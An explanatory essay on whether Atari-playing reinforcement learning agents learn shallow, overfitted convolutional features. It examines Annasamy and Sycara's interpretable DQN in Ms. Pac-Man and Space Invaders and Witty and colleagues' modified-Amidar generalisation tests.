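# Whether the convolutional features of Atari-playing agents are shallow and overfitted

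## How an Atari agent turns pixels into actions, and what the claim says

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it may or may not receive a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Games for the Atari 2600, a home video console from 1977, have been a standard test for such agents for more than a decade. The agents learn to play from the pixels on the screen, and in many games they score as well as people or better.

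An agent's score doesn't show what it has learned. An agent that plays Pong well may track the ball and move the paddle to meet it, or it may have linked a great many particular screens to particular joystick moves. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018) reached a conclusion closer to the second explanation. It studied an agent designed for easy inspection and concluded that the features in the agent's convolutional layers are "extremely shallow" and overfit to play from training. A feature is a number inside the network that responds to some pattern in the input, and the convolutional layers process the image first. How widely the conclusion applies depends partly on the architecture of these networks, some of which can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

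### The game, the score and the Q-value

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave researchers a common interface to the games. The software, usually called ALE, wraps an emulator of the console. It passes the agent a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, accepts one of 18 joystick actions, and normally gives the change in the game's score as the reward. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, so a short string of numbers can describe a game's state, meaning its situation at a given moment. ALE can save and restore states, so an experimenter can return an agent to any saved point in a game. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of play.

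*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, the first agent to learn such games from the screen with a deep neural network. For a state $s$, the network outputs a Q-value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$. The Q-value estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

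Nobody supplies the correct Q-values. Training makes its own target out of what happened next. If action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

that is, the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of the best that can follow, shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$. This is the Bellman target, from an equation that the true Q-values satisfy exactly. Training shifts the weights of the network so as to reduce $(y - Q(s,a))^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in Annasamy and Sycara's agent, a reward 100 decisions ahead counts for about 37% of its face value.

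Policy-gradient agents instead output a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that keeps each update small by removing the incentive to move an action's probability far from its previous value.

With either method, the agent learns only from the score. The training target doesn't favour features that represent a ball or a ghost, so the network can learn any features that reduce its error on the training states. The agent's own play produces those states, and Mnih and colleagues point out that if the best-looking action is to move left, most training samples will come from the left-hand side. They reduce this problem by storing past experience and training on random samples of it, but the stored experience still includes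 only states the agent reached. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists this inability to explore the whole state space among the root causes of poor generalisation.

Researchers use the same design for every game but train a separate network on each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game cannot play another well. So the question about its features is how well they work in new situations within the same game.

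### From the screen to 3,136 features

Before the network receives a screen, a fixed routine converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 84×84 pixels. The image is square because the graphics-card code that Mnih and colleagues used in 2013 accepted only square images. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) traces how this workaround became a convention.

A single still image does not show which way a ball is moving, so the input is a stack of the last four screens. The game runs at 60 frames a second and the agent commonly acts on every fourth frame, so the stack usually spans about a fifth of a second. Because the first layer receives all four screens at once, even its features can encode motion.

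A convolutional layer consists of filters, small grids of weights. Each filter slides over the image in steps of a fixed length, the stride. At every stop it computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, and the network replaces negative sums with zero. The results form a map with one cell per stop. An image of width $i$, a filter of width $k$ and a stride $s$ give a map of width $\lfloor (i-k)/s \rfloor + 1$, a relation that *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) derives by counting the stops. The DQN of 2013 had two such layers. The version that became standard, from 2015, has three:

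| Layer | Filters | Filter size | Stride | Output map | Screen area behind one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8×8 | 4 | 20×20 | 8×8 pixels |
| 2 | 64 | 4×4 | 2 | 9×9 | 20×20 pixels |
| 3 | 64 | 3×3 | 1 | 7×7 | 36×36 pixels |

The last map has 49 cells and 64 channels, one per filter, which makes 3,136 features. These three layers are the encoder. Dense layers come next. Every unit in them has its own weight for each of the 3,136 features, and so for each position on the screen. The final dense layer outputs the Q-values or action probabilities.

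Annasamy and Sycara kept these filter sizes and put a dense layer of 256 units on top. The encoder has about 78,000 adjustable numbers and the dense layer about 803,000, so the dense layer has far more room for memorising. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) still uses this design, training it with PPO and dense layers of only 64 units.

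### How far apart two objects can be

The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the patch of the screen that can affect a single unit. It sets an upper limit on the size of the patterns that a layer can detect, as *Size Matters* (2021) puts it. Trumpp and colleagues write the calculation as

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}$$

where $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field at layer $l$, $k_l$ the width of its filters, and $j_{l-1}$ the distance in screen pixels between neighbouring units of the layer below. A unit in the first layer covers 8 pixels, and its neighbour sits 4 pixels further on. A unit in the second spans four of these, so it covers 8 + 3×4 = 20 pixels, and the spacing doubles to 8. In the last layer the width is 20 + 2×8 = 36.

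Each window is 36 pixels wide, or 43% of the width of the shrunken screen, and covers less than a fifth of the screen's area. Because the windows start 8 pixels apart, two objects that fit together in a 29-pixel square always share at least one window. If they need a square of 30 to 36 pixels, whether they share a window depends on their position. If they span more than 36 pixels, no unit in the encoder receives both. The two paddles in Pong are on opposite sides of the screen, so no convolutional feature can depend on both at once.

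Relations over longer distances therefore have to be computed in the dense layers, which don't share weights across positions. A convolutional filter that responds to "pellet just right of the player" does so anywhere on the screen, because the same weights apply at every position. But when a dense unit learns to link the player in one cell to a ghost in another, what it learns applies only to those two cells. A dense unit can still represent a general relation. For example, if its weights rise row by row for the ball and fall row by row for the paddle, it computes the difference in height between the two wherever they are. However, the architecture doesn't favour such a solution over a long list of special cases, and training has to find it from the positions that came up in play.

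So the convolutional features in the standard network cannot capture relations between distant objects, however well the network is trained. The open question is what the encoder has learned about objects that lie close together. Deeper encoders don't have this limit. Trumpp and colleagues calculate that Impala, a common encoder with 15 convolutional layers, has a receptive field of 141 pixels, which is wider than the 64-pixel images researchers often train it on.

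### Scoring well without looking

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the emulator is deterministic in almost all Atari games, meaning that each game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore also score well by repeating a good sequence of moves, whatever the screen shows.

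They demonstrated the extent of this with the Brute, an algorithm that keeps a tree of the histories it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. The Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, compared with 673 for DQN, and 6,909 in Asterix, compared with 3,501. DQN beat it in the other three games they compared.

Their remedy was sticky actions, which make the game ignore the agent's new choice and repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 at every frame. A memorised sequence soon gets out of sync with the game, because the chance that 20 changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, about 0.3%. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the current ALE documentation, 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers could not detect any lag.

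Under this rule the Brute fell to 148 points in Space Invaders and 308 in Asterix, while DQN scored 687 and 3,123, close to its earlier results. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, reports that the rule usually lowers scores somewhat for DQN and for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN.

This is decent evidence that DQN does not simply replay a list of moves. However, Machado and colleagues used sticky actions in both training and testing, so we can't tell from the comparison how an agent trained on the deterministic game would cope with them. In an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, agents that an evolutionary method had fitted to the deterministic games lost much of their score under mild randomness, while agents trained with randomness held up better.

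Many experiments still leave sticky actions out. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the most popular versions of the games are the "NoFrameskip-v4" ones, in which the probability of a repeat is zero. Annasamy and Sycara list that version of Pong in their supplement.

Sticky actions also detect only one kind of memorising. An agent might store a move for each screen it saw in training. It would usually recover from a repeated action, because the game would still be close to a familiar screen. To expose such an agent, an experimenter has to change the state itself, for example by moving an object to a position it never had in training.

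### Three claims in one

Annasamy and Sycara attribute the shallow features to "the neural network" in their abstract and to the convolutional layers in their introduction. They later write that the agent "does not really model interactions between objects". Together, these passages make three claims, each of which could be true without the others: the features are superficial, they are tied to the training trajectories, and they omit relations between objects.

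This affects how much one can learn from a visual explanation, an image meant to show what a network's output depends on, such as a heat map of the most influential screen regions. If the features are shallow, a bright spot on the ball shows only that those pixels matter, and the viewer supplies the idea that the agent is tracking a ball.

A superficial feature records a colour or a shape at a certain place. An experimenter can test for one by repainting an object, or moving it without changing its role in the game. If the feature stops responding, that is evidence that it is superficial, while continuing to follow the object is evidence against it. Convolutional features are unlikely to be tied to absolute positions across the screen, because the filters are the same everywhere. A pattern that moves 8 pixels to the right produces the same values one cell further right, except near the edge.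 If an agent does depend on absolute positions, the cause is more likely to be in the dense layers, which weight every cell separately.

To test whether the agent is tied to its training trajectories, researchers can give it valid states that it never met in training and that are no harder than the ones it did. The claim gains support if the agent fails there, especially if it repeats its moves from training, and loses support if the agent's score holds up over many such states. Failure alone does not show which layers are at fault. One way to find out is to freeze the encoder and retrain only the dense layers on a wider range of states. If the agent then handles further new states, the convolutional features already carried enough information. If it still fails, and the retraining worked, the encoder is more likely to be at fault.

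Relations need a different test, because an agent can fail in a new state for many other reasons. A probe is a small model trained to read a known quantity from a network's features. It would support the claim if a probe could read the positions of the player and a nearby ghost from the encoder but not which side of the player the ghost is on, and if the agent acted the same when an experimenter moved the ghost to the other side. It would count against the claim if a probe read the relation correctly in parts of the screen it wasn't trained on, more so if the agent's choices changed with the relation. The probe has to be simple, since a powerful one could work out the relation from the two positions. Even a clear negative result would apply only to the layer tested. The dense layers may still compute the relation, and in the standard network they are the only layers that can do so for distant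 objects.

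## The interpretable Q-network in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders

Annasamy and Sycara built i-DQN, an "interpretable DQN" that is easier to inspect than a standard DQN. It computes every Q-value by comparing the current screen with a small set of stored vectors, which a second network can turn into pictures. The pictures suggested that the agent had memorised positions, so the researchers made game states by hand to test whether it behaved as if it had.

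### How the network computes a Q-value

The 256 outputs of the dense layer above the encoder form the embedding, written $h(s)$ for a state $s$. The interpretable DQN compares this embedding with stored vectors of the same length, called keys, whereas an ordinary DQN would pass it through another dense layer to compute the Q-values. Each action has 20 keys, so the network for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, has 180.

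Every key has a value, an amount of future reward between −25 and 25. All actions share the same 20 values, and training never changes them. Annasamy and Sycara write that they drew the values at random, but the labels on their pictures (25, 3, −11 and −25) match an evenly spaced grid with the decimals dropped. The keys start random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

To rate an action, the network takes the dot product of the embedding with each of that action's keys, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A softmax then converts the 20 dot products into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one:

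$$w_i = \frac{\exp(h(s)\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h(s)\cdot k_j)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the $i$-th key of action $a$ and $v_i$ is its value. The Q-value is a weighted average of the 20 values, and the value whose key has the largest dot product gets the most weight.

Take an example with three keys and vectors of only two numbers. The embedding is (1, 2). The keys for the action "right" are (−2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their values are −20, 5 and 20. The dot products are 0, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which gives weights of 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. So the Q-value of going right is

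$$0.042 \times (-20) + 0.114 \times 5 + 0.844 \times 20 \approx 16.6$$

The network also uses the weights to guide exploration. If they are spread over very different values, the agent is unsure what the action will bring, and during training it gets a small bonus for trying such actions. The measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the values under the weights:

$$U(s,a) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i v_i^2 - Q(s,a)^2}$$

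The paper prints the two terms under the root in the opposite order. That must be a slip, because the first term here is never smaller than the second. In the example they are about 357 and 276, so $U$ is 9.0, while the printed order would give the square root of −81.

During training the agent takes the action with the highest $Q + 0.01\,U$. Since all values lie between −25 and 25, $U$ cannot exceed 25, and the bonus cannot exceed 0.25. The agent therefore departs from its top-rated action only when another is almost as good. The Double DQN that Annasamy and Sycara trained for comparison sometimes moves at random instead. (Double DQN is a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate Q-values.)

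### The four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = 1.0\,L_{\text{Bellman}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{distributional}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{diversity}}$$

The Bellman loss is the usual squared gap between the Q-value and its target. The distributional loss treats the 20 attention weights as probabilities over 20 fixed values of future reward. To build its target, it takes the weights of the best action in the next state, multiplies each value by the discount factor, adds the reward just received, and redistributes the probabilities over the original 20 values. Training moves the current weights towards this target distribution.

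The reconstruction loss makes the pictures possible. A decoder, made of a dense layer and a series of deconvolutional layers that build up an image step by step, tries to redraw the screen from the 256 numbers of the embedding. The loss is half the sum of the squared pixel errors:

$$L_{\text{reconstruction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the redrawn screen. This loss also changes the embedding, because training adjusts the decoder and the rest of the network together.

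The diversity loss stops the network from relying on a handful of keys. In each batch of 32 states, it penalises any overlap between the attention weights of different states. It also penalises a state that spreads its weight over several keys. With 32 states and only 20 keys, some states must share keys, so the loss cannot reach zero. In practice, each state's weights settle on a few keys.

### Scores after 10 million frames

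Annasamy and Sycara trained the agent for 10 million frames, about 46 hours of play, in eight games. The last column of the table gives published scores for Double DQN after 200 million frames.

| Game | Double DQN, 10M frames | Interpretable DQN, 10M frames | Double DQN, 200M frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,533 | 2,381 | 3,748 |
| Freeway | 22.5 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Frostbite | 754 | 3,968 | 1,683 |
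| Gravitar | 280 | 517 | 412 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,251 | 6,132 | 2,711 |
| Q*bert | 10,227 | 19,138 | 15,089 |
| Space Invaders | 563 | 979 | 2,526 |
| Venture | 71 | 985 | 98 |

Annasamy and Sycara's interpretable DQN beat their own Double DQN in every game, and in five of the eight it also beat the published scores from training 20 times as long. For each game, they averaged the best training score from each of three runs, which inflates the results for both agents. The two agents also explored differently, so the table doesn't show how much the keys contributed.

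The table shows that the agent was a strong Ms. Pac-Man player for its time, which answers the objection that it had learned too little to have good features. The objection is stronger for Space Invaders, where the agent's 979 points are well under half of what Double DQN eventually reached.

### Turning keys into pictures

After training, Annasamy and Sycara gave the decoder a key in place of an embedding, which they call inverting the key. The resulting picture is meant to show what a screen looks like when the agent expects a certain reward from a certain action. They call it a global explanation because it doesn't depend on any input, whereas a saliency map is local because it explains the network's output for one screen. Such global explanations are rare. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and lists only two others that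 visualise how a DQN represents Atari states internally.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the images decoded from keys with a value of 25 contain yellow blobs in many places, which differ between actions. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the blobs are the player's character and that the agent memorises her positions. If so, the agent goes right and predicts a return of 25 whenever she is at one of the positions in the image for "right". They show five screens where the agent's choice fits the image in this way. In Space Invaders, the images seem to contain particular combinations of ship and alien positions from training. The images for Pong and Q*bert are mostly noisy.

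An agent that has only memorised positions could well produce such pictures, but an agent that understands the game might too, because each key has to match many different states. Suppose an agent has learned to go right whenever there is a pellet just to the right of the player. It will expect a good return from "right" in states with the player all over the maze. A key that matches all these states will be something like an average of their embeddings, which the decoder is likely to turn into a blend of screens, with faint players in many places and faint pellets everywhere. Nobody could tell from this picture that each player had a pellet just to her right.

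The keys with a value of 25 may cover an especially broad range of states. A pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points, so three pellets in quick succession bring more than 25, the highest value the network can represent. DQN training normally avoids this by clipping rewards, which counts every positive reward as 1, but the paper's list of settings has "No" under reward clipping. If that entry is right, the top key for an action must represent nearly every state in which the action goes well.

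Another difficulty is that the keys are weights trained to tell states apart, not stored screens. Taking the dot product of an embedding with 20 keys is the same calculation that an ordinary dense layer does with 20 rows of weights. A softmax depends only on the differences between the dot products, so adding the same vector to all 20 keys of an action changes neither the attention weights nor the Q-values. In the example above, adding (3, −1) to each key raises the dot products from 0, 1 and 3 to 1, 2 and 4, and the Q-value is still 16.6. But the decoder would draw different pictures from the new keys, so the same behaviour is compatible with many sets of pictures.

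Annasamy and Sycara answer that the keys lie close to the embeddings of real states, which the decoder can reconstruct. In their t-SNE plots, which show long vectors in two dimensions and place similar ones near each other, the keys lie inside well-separated clusters of states. This gives their answer some support, although t-SNE distorts distances and the decoder was not trained on keys. They also moved in steps from a key to the embedding of a real state and decoded each point. The decoder could reconstruct most of the points, but near the keys the shapes and colours of the objects were not always clear.

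### What the decoder leaves out

The pictures also depend on the reconstruction loss, which weights every pixel equally, so large objects affect it much more than small ones. Suppose that a pellet covers two pixels and that leaving it out makes each pixel wrong by half of the full brightness range. With the weight of 0.05, the omission adds 0.05 × ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.0125 to the total loss, whereas an error of one point in a Q-value adds 1 to the Bellman loss. The reconstruction loss therefore does very little to train the network to keep a pellet in the embedding or the decoder to draw one. Even if the Bellman loss led the embedding to include pellets, the pictures might not show them.

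Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured how much of a game's state such embeddings contain. They trained several kinds of encoder without any reward, each with an embedding of 256 numbers, and used linear probes to read off quantities such as the coordinates of objects. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. One encoder was a variational autoencoder, which learns by redrawing the screen from a noisy version of its embedding. It scored 0.18 for the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, about the same as a network with random, untrained weights (0.19). Always guessing the most common value scored 0.14, and an encoder trained directly on the right answers scored 0.66. An embedding of this size can therefore hold a good deal of information about small objects,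 but an encoder that learns by redrawing the screen captures little of it.

With all quantities combined, the autoencoder scored somewhat higher than the untrained network in both games, with 0.56 against 0.49 in Ms. Pac-Man and 0.52 against 0.41 in Space Invaders. The interpretable DQN also learns from rewards, so these figures may understate what its embedding contains.

The same weakness appears in world models, which are networks that learn to predict a game so that an agent can practise inside the predictions. *Drama* (2024) reports that the Breakout frames generated by its smallest model often lack the ball, and that a larger model restores it. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that models trained with a reconstruction loss commonly miss small objects, and adds a different training objective to prevent this.

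Annasamy and Sycara's experiments with the loss weights show that better pictures don't always accompany better play. When they raised the reconstruction weight to 0.5 and then to 5, the pictures improved but the score in Ms. Pac-Man fell by about half, to 3,245 and 3,013 respectively. When they instead raised the Bellman and distributional weights to 10, the agent still scored 5,267, but the pictures became poor and sometimes contained no game objects. The agent must have taken some account of the objects to score so well, so an object's absence from a picture is weak evidence that the agent ignores it.

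### Do the pictures predict what the agent does?

To check the pictures against the agent's choices, Annasamy and Sycara decoded every key and built a second decision rule that uses only images. The rule compares the current screen with the 20 pictures for each action by cosine similarity, which measures how alike two images are pixel by pixel. It then applies the agent's formulas to these similarities to compute attention weights, Q-values and a choice of action. The agreement score is the percentage of moves on which the rule and the agent choose the same action, averaged over five stretches of play.

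They tried four decoders on Ms. Pac-Man screens, both in full-size colour and in the usual shrunken greyscale. In the variational autoencoders, a setting called β controls how strongly training pulls the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution.

| Decoder | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 30.8% | 19.9% |
| Variational, β = 0 | 29.8% | 18.1% |
| Variational, β = 0.01 | 16.8% | 11.0% |
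| Deeper variational, β = 0 | 23.7% | 14.6% |

The best agreement was about 31%, compared with about 11% for random choices among nine actions. Annasamy and Sycara write that scores of 80 to 90% would have suggested that the network memorises arrangements of objects. They suggest that the decoder may not work well on keys it was not trained on.

Even 31% is less impressive than it looks, because 11% is too low a baseline. Three actions (right, down-left and up-left) make up nearly 65% of the agent's choices, so the most common of them must account for at least 21%. Always picking that action would beat every greyscale score in the table. The pictures from the decoder with β = 0.01 also suggest that the baseline is too low, since they contain almost no objects but still reach 16.8% in colour.

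On the other hand, the low scores are also weak evidence against memorisation, because an agent that had memorised positions could easily fail this test. Cosine similarity covers the whole image, most of which is the same maze in every screen, so the player's few pixels hardly affect it. The softmax also flattens the differences. Cosine similarity between images without negative pixels runs from 0 to 1, so no single picture can get more than about 12.5% of the weight, whereas the agent puts most of its weight on a few keys.

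### States made by hand

The stronger evidence comes from the agent's behaviour. Annasamy and Sycara set up valid game states that the agent had not seen in training, choosing them to match what the pictures suggested. A later survey of how researchers use saliency maps singles them out for testing their own interpretation in this way.

In Ms. Pac-Man, Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet right next to a path that the agent had followed in training. If the agent had learned that pellets beside the player are worth eating, it should have made the short detour, but it left the pellet and repeated its moves from training. Its attention weights were also sharply concentrated at the start, which means it was confident. They infer that the embedding probably didn't register the pellet at all.

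In Space Invaders, the agent had a habit of shooting from the far left of the screen, which let it clear a triangular formation of aliens and reach the next level. With the triangle turned upside down, the agent again tried to shoot from the left and failed to clear the aliens.

The supplement has a few more cases from Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent leaves a pellet or repeats old moves. One of them involves the plain Double DQN, which has no keys, decoder or reconstruction loss. This suggests that the failure isn't just a product of the interpretable network's unusual design.

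In a last test, Annasamy and Sycara took four training screens in which the agent had chosen four different directions, and merged them by keeping the brightest value at each pixel. The merged screen shows the player in four places at once, which is impossible in the game. All four actions received strong attention. They then made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much each action's Q-value changed. The map for each action highlighted nearly the same region as in the original screen. They conclude that the keys respond separately to particular regions where the player is, and not to how objects relate to each other.

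They admit that such a state is probably meaningless, but it does show that an extra player elsewhere on the screen doesn't suppress the response to the first one. We can't tell from this whether the agent relates a player to the pellets next to her, because each of the four players was probably copied from the original screen along with her surroundings. An agent that responded to "player with a pellet on her right" would also have reacted to all four.

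In both the pellet and the alien examples, the agent repeated its training behaviour where a different move looked better. But there are only a few such cases, and Annasamy and Sycara chose them by hand after watching the agent play. They don't report how many states they tried or how often the agent adapted, so the examples don't show how common this behaviour is.

The tests also lack a control. The uneaten pellet is a failure only if the detour was worth making, given where the ghosts were and what else there was to eat. We would also want to know how the agent treats ordinary pellets just off its path. The upside-down triangle may be a harder formation to clear, and the agent was already mediocre at Space Invaders. Having other agents or people play from the same states would have helped interpret both results.

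The way they made the states adds to the uncertainty. Their software gave no access to the game's internal state, so a person had to play to the required position. The ghosts, the timing and the other pellets may have differed from the training path as well. If they did, the agent's persistence would be more striking, but it would be harder to tell which changes the agent had ignored.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the inference from the confident attention to a missing pellet. Attention weights show how the embedding compares with the keys. The embedding could register the pellet in a way that hardly changes these comparisons, and the weights would stay concentrated. Comparing the embeddings of the same screen with and without the pellet would have settled the point. A difference close to zero would mean that the pellet was lost before the embedding was compared with the keys.

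### The argument from incentives

Annasamy and Sycara also explain why this would happen. They argue that even if the network were given the correct Q-values, it would have "no incentive" to model relations between objects as long as it could fit a finite set of training examples using features of particular situations.

A network can bring the Bellman loss to zero either by recognising each training screen from the player's position and a few other details, or by learning how pellets, ghosts and the player interact. The two kinds of network differ only on screens that didn't come up in training.

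This argument shows that training permits memorising, but not that training leads to it. The solution the network reaches also depends on its architecture, how training proceeds, and how varied the screens are. A general rule covers many screens with few weights, whereas memorising individual screens uses more of the network's capacity with each new one. Memorising should therefore decrease as the training states become more varied. Annasamy and Sycara themselves cite a study in which agents trained on too few simple mazes tend to repeat their old routes in new ones.

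Annasamy and Sycara's agent had rather little variety in its training experience. It explored by choosing between nearly equal actions, and its memory held only 10,000 steps, about 11 minutes of play, compared with a million for the 2013 DQN. They point out that an agent that collects its own training examples is prone to overfitting anyway, and these settings probably made that worse. So their conclusion that the agent "does not know general relationships" after 10 million frames may hold for this training regime but not for agents that see more of the game.

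### Which layers are responsible?

None of the tests separates the convolutional layers from the rest of the network. The paper's notation obscures this by writing the embedding as $h(s) = \text{Conv}(s)$, although the embedding is the output of the dense layer that follows the convolutions. The keys, decoded pictures and attention weights all belong to this later stage, and the agent's moves depend on the whole network.

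This considerably weakens the claim about the encoder. Suppose the convolutional layers contained a perfect detector for Ms. Pac-Man, one that responded only to her, anywhere in the maze. Its output would be a map with one active cell, at her position. Because the dense layer has a separate weight for each cell, it could still learn a list of positions in which going right had led to reward. The keys would then decode into yellow blobs in fixed places, and the agent could ignore a new pellet, even with excellent convolutional features.

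The full-size colour version, which gave the highest agreement score, probably has a much larger dense layer than the standard network. If Annasamy and Sycara kept the same filters, the last convolutional map has 22×16 cells instead of 7×7, and the dense layer has about 5.8 million weights instead of 803,000. Each window of the last convolutional layer would then span only 36 of the screen's 160 pixels in width, so the network would rely even more on the dense layer to relate objects.

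More recent work also points to the connection between the convolutional and dense layers. The Impala encoder normally joins all cells of its final feature maps into one long list, so the dense layer receives information about where each feature occurred. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) instead averaged each map over all its cells, which discards most of that information. Their agents became better at new levels in Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. The gains, which were largest in games where the view doesn't follow the player, suggest that the network had become less sensitive to shifts in position.

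*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly identifies the connection between the encoder and the dense layers as a bottleneck, and finds that the same averaging step matches or outperforms more elaborate remedies. In both cases the convolutional layers were retrained from scratch with the rest of the network, so their features may have improved too. Still, it is plausible from these results that an agent can be tied to fixed positions because of how the dense layers use the convolutional features, even when the features themselves are sound.

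### What the study supports

The behavioural finding holds up best. A strong Ms. Pac-Man agent passed a pellet next to its path and continued with moves from training, and it did similar things in a few other states. One clear case is enough to show that an agent doesn't reliably follow a rule such as "eat the pellet beside you", but a handful of chosen cases can't show how often it breaks the rule. The plain Double DQN failed in a similar way, which makes the finding more interesting, but there is only one example of this.

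The evidence that the agent ignores relations between objects is weaker. The agent didn't act on one relation, between the player and a new pellet, when doing so seemed worthwhile. But it might represent such relations only in familiar parts of the maze, or represent them and give them too little weight. The claim that the convolutional features are "extremely shallow" has the least support, since every observation in the paper comes from a later stage of the network.

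The pictures helped Annasamy and Sycara choose which states to test by leading them to suspect that the agent relies on the player's position. For future work, they propose detecting an agent's biases automatically and using them to generate meaningful test states, instead of making each one by hand.

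## Amidar with one line segment filled in

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The player runs around a grid of tracks, a little as in Ms. Pac-Man. A line segment is a piece of track between two junctions, and the player scores by covering each of the 88 segments for the first time. Five enemies travel along the same tracks, and the episode ends when one of them touches the player.

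In their leading example, a trained agent started in its usual position, and the only change was that one line segment was already filled in. The board was, if anything, slightly closer to completion than usual, yet the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

### The rebuilt game and the agent

The simulator, Intervenidar, closely imitates the Atari game and lets an experimenter directly set which segments exist, which are filled, and where the player and enemies are. The game then draws the screen as usual. This differs from an adversarial attack, which alters pixels to mislead a network while the game stays the same.

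Amidar is deterministic. The player always starts in the same place, and the enemies move along fixed loops at constant speed. Intervenidar reproduces this with a table that gives each enemy's position at each moment, regardless of what the player does.

The agent was a DQN with three refinements that were then state of the art: the Double DQN loss, a memory that replays surprising experiences more often, and a "dueling" design, which estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately and then combines them. Its input was the usual stack of four greyscale screens, and every increase in score counted as a reward of 1. Its training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

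### Three kinds of state

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Witty and colleagues divide the valid states of a game into three sets, according to which policies could reach them from the normal start. They give good performance on each set its own name.

| States | How the agent could get there | Good performance |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | By following its own learned policy | Repetition |
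| Off-policy | Only by following some other policy | Interpolation |
| Unreachable | Not under any policy, though the game's rules cover them | Extrapolation |

To count as reachable, a state must come up with a probability above some small threshold. Good performance in a state $s$ then requires two things:

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

$\hat v(s)$ is the network's estimate of future reward from state $s$, $v_\pi(s)$ is what the agent's policy $\pi$ earns from there on average, and $v^*(s)$ is what the best possible policy would earn. When $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small, the agent has to predict its own results accurately and play nearly optimally. For off-policy and unreachable states, the same conditions apply to the Q-value of every action.

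Their argument for testing on unreachable states uses the example of an agent that has a table with one entry per state and action instead of a neural network. Given enough exploration, it could visit every reachable state and learn the right values, which would give it perfect repetition and interpolation. Most people would still not say that it generalises, because it has no learned values for states missing from the table, and only a test on unreachable states would reveal this.

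An outsider who tests an agent often doesn't know which states it met in training, and an off-policy state might have come up there by chance. A shorter workshop version, *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that changing the board before play begins guarantees a starting state the agent has never seen, because the unmodified game always starts the same way.

Since the best possible value is usually unknown, they measure two other quantities. Total accumulated reward (TAR) is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from a given state onwards. Value estimate error (VEE) is $\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$, so a positive error means that the network predicts more reward than the agent gets. The two are most informative together, because a low TAR might only mean that little reward was available from that state, in which case a good network should also predict a low reward.

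### Five changes to the board

To create off-policy states, Witty and colleagues had the agent take over a game from a person or a differently trained agent, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game. To create unreachable states, they made five kinds of change to the game before play began. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of change to measure how much reward was available. The last column gives the benchmark agent's reward as a share of the baseline agent's.

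| Change | Details | Benchmark agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies removed | One to four, chosen at random | 14% |
| Enemy shifted | One enemy, 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Segment added | One new vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Segments filled | One to four, not next to each other | 77% |
| Random player start | Any free tile with at least one tile between player and enemies | 90% |

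The agent did worst with filled segments and with random player starts. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment. The benchmark figures of 77% and 90% show that a network of this kind can play these boards fairly well. The tests in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders lacked this control.

The 14% for removed enemies is odd, because removing enemies should make the game easier. A player who repeated the normal route would be at least as safe as before. The low figure is therefore probably due to a training run that went wrong rather than to the difficulty of those boards.

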